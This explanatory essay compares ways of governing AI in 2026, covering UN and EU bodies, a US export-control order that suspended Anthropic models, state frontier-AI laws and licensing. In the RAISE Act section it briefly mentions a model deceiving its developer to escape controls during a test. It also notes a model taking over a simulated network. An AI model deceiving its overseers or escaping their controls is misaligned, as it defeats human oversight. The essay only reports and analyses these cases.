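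Guterres sets out his call for a framework within a year in Bridgetown. He wanted a shared understanding of new risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He told the Security Council that he also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. The UN panel and the network of institutes have begun some of this work. The independent oversight he also wants is the difficult part, because an overseer would need the right to contradict a developer or a government and enough access to know when to do so. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work toward the November 2027 deadline.

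### Who can inspect a developer or compel a state

None of the new bodies can inspect a developer against its government's wishes, and none can compel a state. The Security Council could, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

The EU, which is an international organisation, is an exception. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, evaluate the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company if it refuses. The Commission can also take a member state that breaks EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose penalties. These powers rest on decades of shared courts and a common market. European governments also gave up less than the US or Chinese government would by accepting similar powers, because most of the leading developers they agreed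 to inspect are foreign.

The European Court of Human Rights, which can rule against any member of the Council of Europe, has already applied a treaty from 1950 to a case about AI. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and the police apparently used face recognition to find him. In 2023 the court held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression and awarded him €9,800 in damages. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe and passed a law against carrying out the court's recent judgments, and the court had no way to make it comply.

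### Whether only weak agencies are feasible

WAICO is good evidence that states can still found an international organisation quickly. Its founders signed less than a year after Li proposed it, whereas the IAEA's statute entered into force three and a half years after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. But WAICO's agreement requires very little of its members, and the organisation is not yet operating.

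WAICO's low demands only partly explain why countries joined it, because the Paris Call also asked for little and attracted only six countries. WAICO offers its members training, technology and a say in technical standards, while the Paris Call offers much less to a country without an AI industry. The IAEA also attracted many of its members with technical help. A new agency's ability to attract poorer states may therefore depend as much on what it can give them as on how little it asks of them.

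A stronger agency may still be possible. An inspectorate for frontier models would need only two governments to agree at first, and the main obstacle in 2026 was that one of them, the United States, rejected global governance on principle. An election or a serious accident could change that position, and American policy already moved during the year from flat refusal towards talks with China. But the breach of Hugging Face was a serious accident, and in the following months governments produced declarations, a dialogue and a voluntary accord, but no new powers of inspection.

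Some supporters hope that a weak body will acquire powers later. The IAEA did, but the NPT came 13 years after its founding and the Additional Protocol 40 years after. The IAEA could also ask for inspections in return for its help. WAICO could offer a similar exchange, because many of its members want models, chips and training, but its founders have promised help without asking for inspections.

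## New agency or adapted law, and what each costs

If governments agreed to inspect AI developers, they could give the work to one central body or divide it among several. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, draw on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare these options. Two of the six considerations they discuss favour a central body, two count against it, and two depend on how governments design it.

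### One body or several

One argument for a central organisation is that it has more political influence over states and other organisations. The WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. That example also shows a drawback, since environmental policy gave way. Another argument is that scattered treaties can undermine each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase those down until 2016.

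A central body also costs less to run and to take part in than many separate ones, which have to compete for the same scarce machine-learning specialists. A small country or a charity can't send people to the meetings of twenty organisations, so AI companies, which can, may meet less opposition there.

However, central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on 38 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also produced TRIPS and the WTO. Cihon and colleagues add that a central body can be brittle. It may be unable to adapt when the technology changes, and if it failed publicly, it could discredit better proposals. Lobbyists may also find one organisation cheaper to influence than many,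 although powerful companies are best able to lobby all of them. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation would make a central body less brittle.

The other point against centralisation is that strict rules deter states from joining, so rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has since left it twice.

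For frontier AI, however, breadth need not mean a large number of countries. Roughly,

reduction in risk = share of computing power covered × reduction where the rules apply

The number of signatures is a poor measure of an AI treaty, because the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the AI computing power in large clusters. Suppose that weak rules reduce the risk by 10 per cent where they apply and strict rules by 60 per cent. A weak agreement that every state joined would reduce the total risk by 10 per cent. A strict agreement between the United States and China alone would reduce it by 54 per cent, and a strict agreement among all the other states by 6 per cent. The 10 and 60 per cent are invented, and the calculation ignores dangerous abilities that spread to small models.

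The last two considerations, forum shopping and coordination, have varying effects. Forum shopping means moving an issue to whichever organisation seems likely to give the best result. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN development body to WIPO and then to the WTO, over poorer countries' protests. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN forum to get a ban elsewhere. A central body can stop rules from conflicting, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves. The postwar trade agreements, for example, merged into the WTO, though it took decades.

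Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether existing bodies conflict, cooperate and fill gaps. The paper supports each consideration with only a few examples, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI governance will likely be spread across many institutions, and defends that arrangement. AI requires scientific assessment, common standards, wider access and collective security, and different institutions can work on these at the same time. Their membership can vary by subject, with all states in some, a few capable states in others, and companies where governments need their knowledge. Governments can also begin with non-binding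 agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty. The paper acknowledges that such a system has gaps and duplication because nobody is in charge, and that rival powers can set up competing bodies. It cites cyberspace as a cautionary example of how far this can go.

Something like Carnegie's regime complex now exists, but it fills gaps poorly, since none of the new bodies can inspect a developer against its government's wishes. Their rules rarely conflict, largely because so few are binding. China's creation of WAICO outside the UN looks like the forum shopping that both papers expected. The best evidence of stronger powers over developers in 2026 comes from national governments, American states and the EU.

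### An old law used in three days

The US government acted fastest, by using a law that Congress had not written for AI. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

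The Commerce Department often sends exporters private letters like this, mainly about semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied partly on its authority over emerging technologies and partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Neither clearly applied. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had that authority. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

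On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The general withdrawal had lasted 19 days.

It is hard to tell whether the order was a mistake. Withdrawing a model is worthwhile if

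chance that withdrawal prevents an attack × damage from the attack > cost of withdrawal

If losing the models cost users $1 billion and a serious attack would cost $50 billion, the suspension needed more than a 2 per cent chance of preventing an attack to be worthwhile. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had seen evidence only of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. If so, an attacker could have used another model, and the chance was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying this. The government had some grounds for its fear, since Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had been the first model to take over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't settle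 the matter.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said the government made its own risk assessments, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to all.

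The order also made a supposedly voluntary scheme less voluntary. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The executive order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Yet on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it was not cleared for a broad release until 8 July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau could restrict models if they did not follow the executive order's procedure.

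In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls the result licensing in all but name. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not. Developers can't prepare for a threshold they can't see, so secrecy favours established companies, even if unintentionally.

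Conner's think tank often opposes Trump but does not oppose the power itself. Conner wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The sharpest critics of the June order therefore objected mainly to its lack of rules.

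### New duties in California, New York and Illinois

California and New York instead published their rules first and gave officials little power to stop a release. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are similar because New York rewrote its law to match California's more closely.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
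| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
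| Who sues violators | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In both states a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. New York's attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks its framework or makes misleading statements about it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in the FTC's privacy cases, though, the company chooses most of what it promises. Injured people cannot sue under the act.

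New York comes closer to having a dedicated AI regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's new office can write further rules, which California's agency generally cannot. Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also pay the office's running costs. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that registration opened on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a special unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

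Whether New York's act would have required OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face depends on how the act defines its terms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most kinds of reportable incident require a death, an injury or harm from such a catastrophe, and nobody has reported any of these from the breach. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Even then, OpenAI could have argued that the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it, or did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The kind of near miss from which regulators would learn most could therefore go unreported, unless the office uses its rule-making power to ask for more.

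The penalties are also small. New York's $3 million maximum is 0.015 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. Earlier versions of the bill set the fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could find out before an accident whether a company follows its framework, whereas the California and New York offices depend heavily on what companies tell them.

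Three state laws would not necessarily require three separate bureaucracies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. Whether the laws will last is more uncertain. The federal government wants one light national standard, and Trump has told agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with it. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department has already joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

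### The EU's AI Office

The European Union created a specialist regulator, the AI Office, in 2024. The office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models on its behalf. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. The Commission can demand documents, test models and order their withdrawal, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. Fines are limited to 3 per cent of turnover, as they are for breaches of Article 14, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

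These powers took years to establish. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could not fine the developers of such models until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office has had its full powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge its enforcement.

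Before then the office relied on the voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This gave the office a working relationship with most of the leading developers, but those that stayed out could wait to comply until the Commission had the power to penalise them.

The office also both promotes and supervises European AI, and these two jobs may conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry it regulated. The EU might eventually need to separate the two jobs too if it wants the public to trust decisions that favour European developers.

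### For and against a licensing agency

None of these arrangements openly requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin make a case for going further. They argue that rules on particular uses are not enough and that legislators should also regulate the technology itself. A frontier model has no single use for a regulator to judge. A rule on the model itself also needs applying only once, whereas the model may have thousands of uses.

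A related argument is that legislatures usually act after a disaster. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, in July 2010, nine months after unemployment had peaked at 10 per cent. The economy recovered from that delay, but people might not be able to recover from losing control of a system more capable than its makers, or from the release of an engineered disease.

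Opponents of a licensing agency worry about how it would be used in ordinary years. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for later governments. It prefers voluntary testing at CAISI before release. The June order set up a similar arrangement, and the government then used export controls to pressure companies. This supports the institute's warning about political power, but it also shows that a choke point can exist without a formal licence. As Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues, the administration had opposed licensing and ended up with an arbitrary version of it.

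Licensing may also be too slow. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in ten months. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in hacking skills, so one might match a new frontier model before a ten-month review of it ended. But AI reviews can be faster. OpenAI waited 12 days after the limited release of GPT-5.6 for clearance. A short review gives officials less time to find a hidden danger, and it works only if they already have the staff and tests.

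Licensing officials are also likely to be too cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster, while few people would notice a useful model that arrives late or never. Fixed costs favour large companies as well. An application that costs $5 million is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $50 million. A high threshold for licensing would spare most small companies, provided that legislators kept it up to date.

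These objections are strong against licensing AI in general, but weaker against a power to delay a few frontier models for a few weeks, under published criteria and with a quick appeal. Even then, legislators would have to trust an agency with judgements that scientists cannot yet make reliably.

The table compares the options on seven criteria. Its example of an existing agency using old powers is the Commerce Department, and its main example of a new regulator is the EU's AI Office.

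| | Courts applying ordinary law | Existing agency with old powers | New national or regional AI regulator | International organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years per case | Days | Years to create, then possibly weeks per decision | Usually years, and longer if members disagree |
| Expertise | Each side hires its own experts | Borrowed from other offices | Permanent staff, if it can compete with company salaries | Permanent staff, plus experts from members |
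| Reach across borders | Defendants with assets or customers in the country | Domestic companies and what they export | Companies that want to sell in its market | Only states that consent |
| Capture by industry | Harder, because judges hear many kinds of case | Possible through private contact with officials | A constant risk, because it deals with the same few companies | One target for lobbyists, including governments |
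| Accountability | Public reasons and appeals | Weak when orders and evidence are secret | Published rules and court review | Mostly to governments, not the public |
| Acting before harm | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if the law allows it | Only if members carry out its decisions |
| Cost of error | Falls mainly on the parties to the case | Every user can lose a product overnight | Spreads across a whole market | Affects all members and is hard to reverse |

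### Four systems

The best option depends on the system. Open-weight models are the hardest case because developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The US framework leaves out such models, including advanced Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Congress or a regulator might try to restrict publication in the US, but Thorlin argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to do so.

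In the table, "reporting and testing duties" means rules like those in the new state laws or California's law on companion chatbots. "Licensing" means permission from a national agency before release.

| | Ordinary law | Reporting and testing duties | Licensing | International organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring filter | Fairly good: discrimination law already applies, but rejected applicants may not know that software was involved | Good: a test before sale can catch an error that would otherwise recur at hundreds of employers | Poor: an agency would have to approve a great many products whose effects depend on the employer | Little to add: it could standardise tests, but the harm and the court are usually in one country |
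| Companion chatbot | Partial: lawsuits can compensate families and change designs, but only after an injury and only if the company can pay | Good: legislators can require crisis referrals and age checks, though they still need evidence that these work | Doubtful: it might suit products made for children, but people also use general chatbots as companions | Little to add: countries disagree about speech and about how to protect children |
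| Frontier model with dangerous skills | Weak: the damage may exceed the developer's assets, and the attacker may be abroad | Useful but incomplete: officials learn about a danger without necessarily being able to stop the release | Strongest case: there are few developers, and a delay can give defenders time to repair their systems | Useful if the United States and China agree: inspectors could check large computing sites, though not whether a model is safe |
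| Open-weight model copied abroad | Weak: courts can punish misuse at home but may have no hold over the foreign developer | Limited: tests help before publication, if the developer does business in the country | Limited: a refusal works only before publication and only on developers the agency can reach | Potentially useful for common rules on what to publish, but it cannot recall existing copies |
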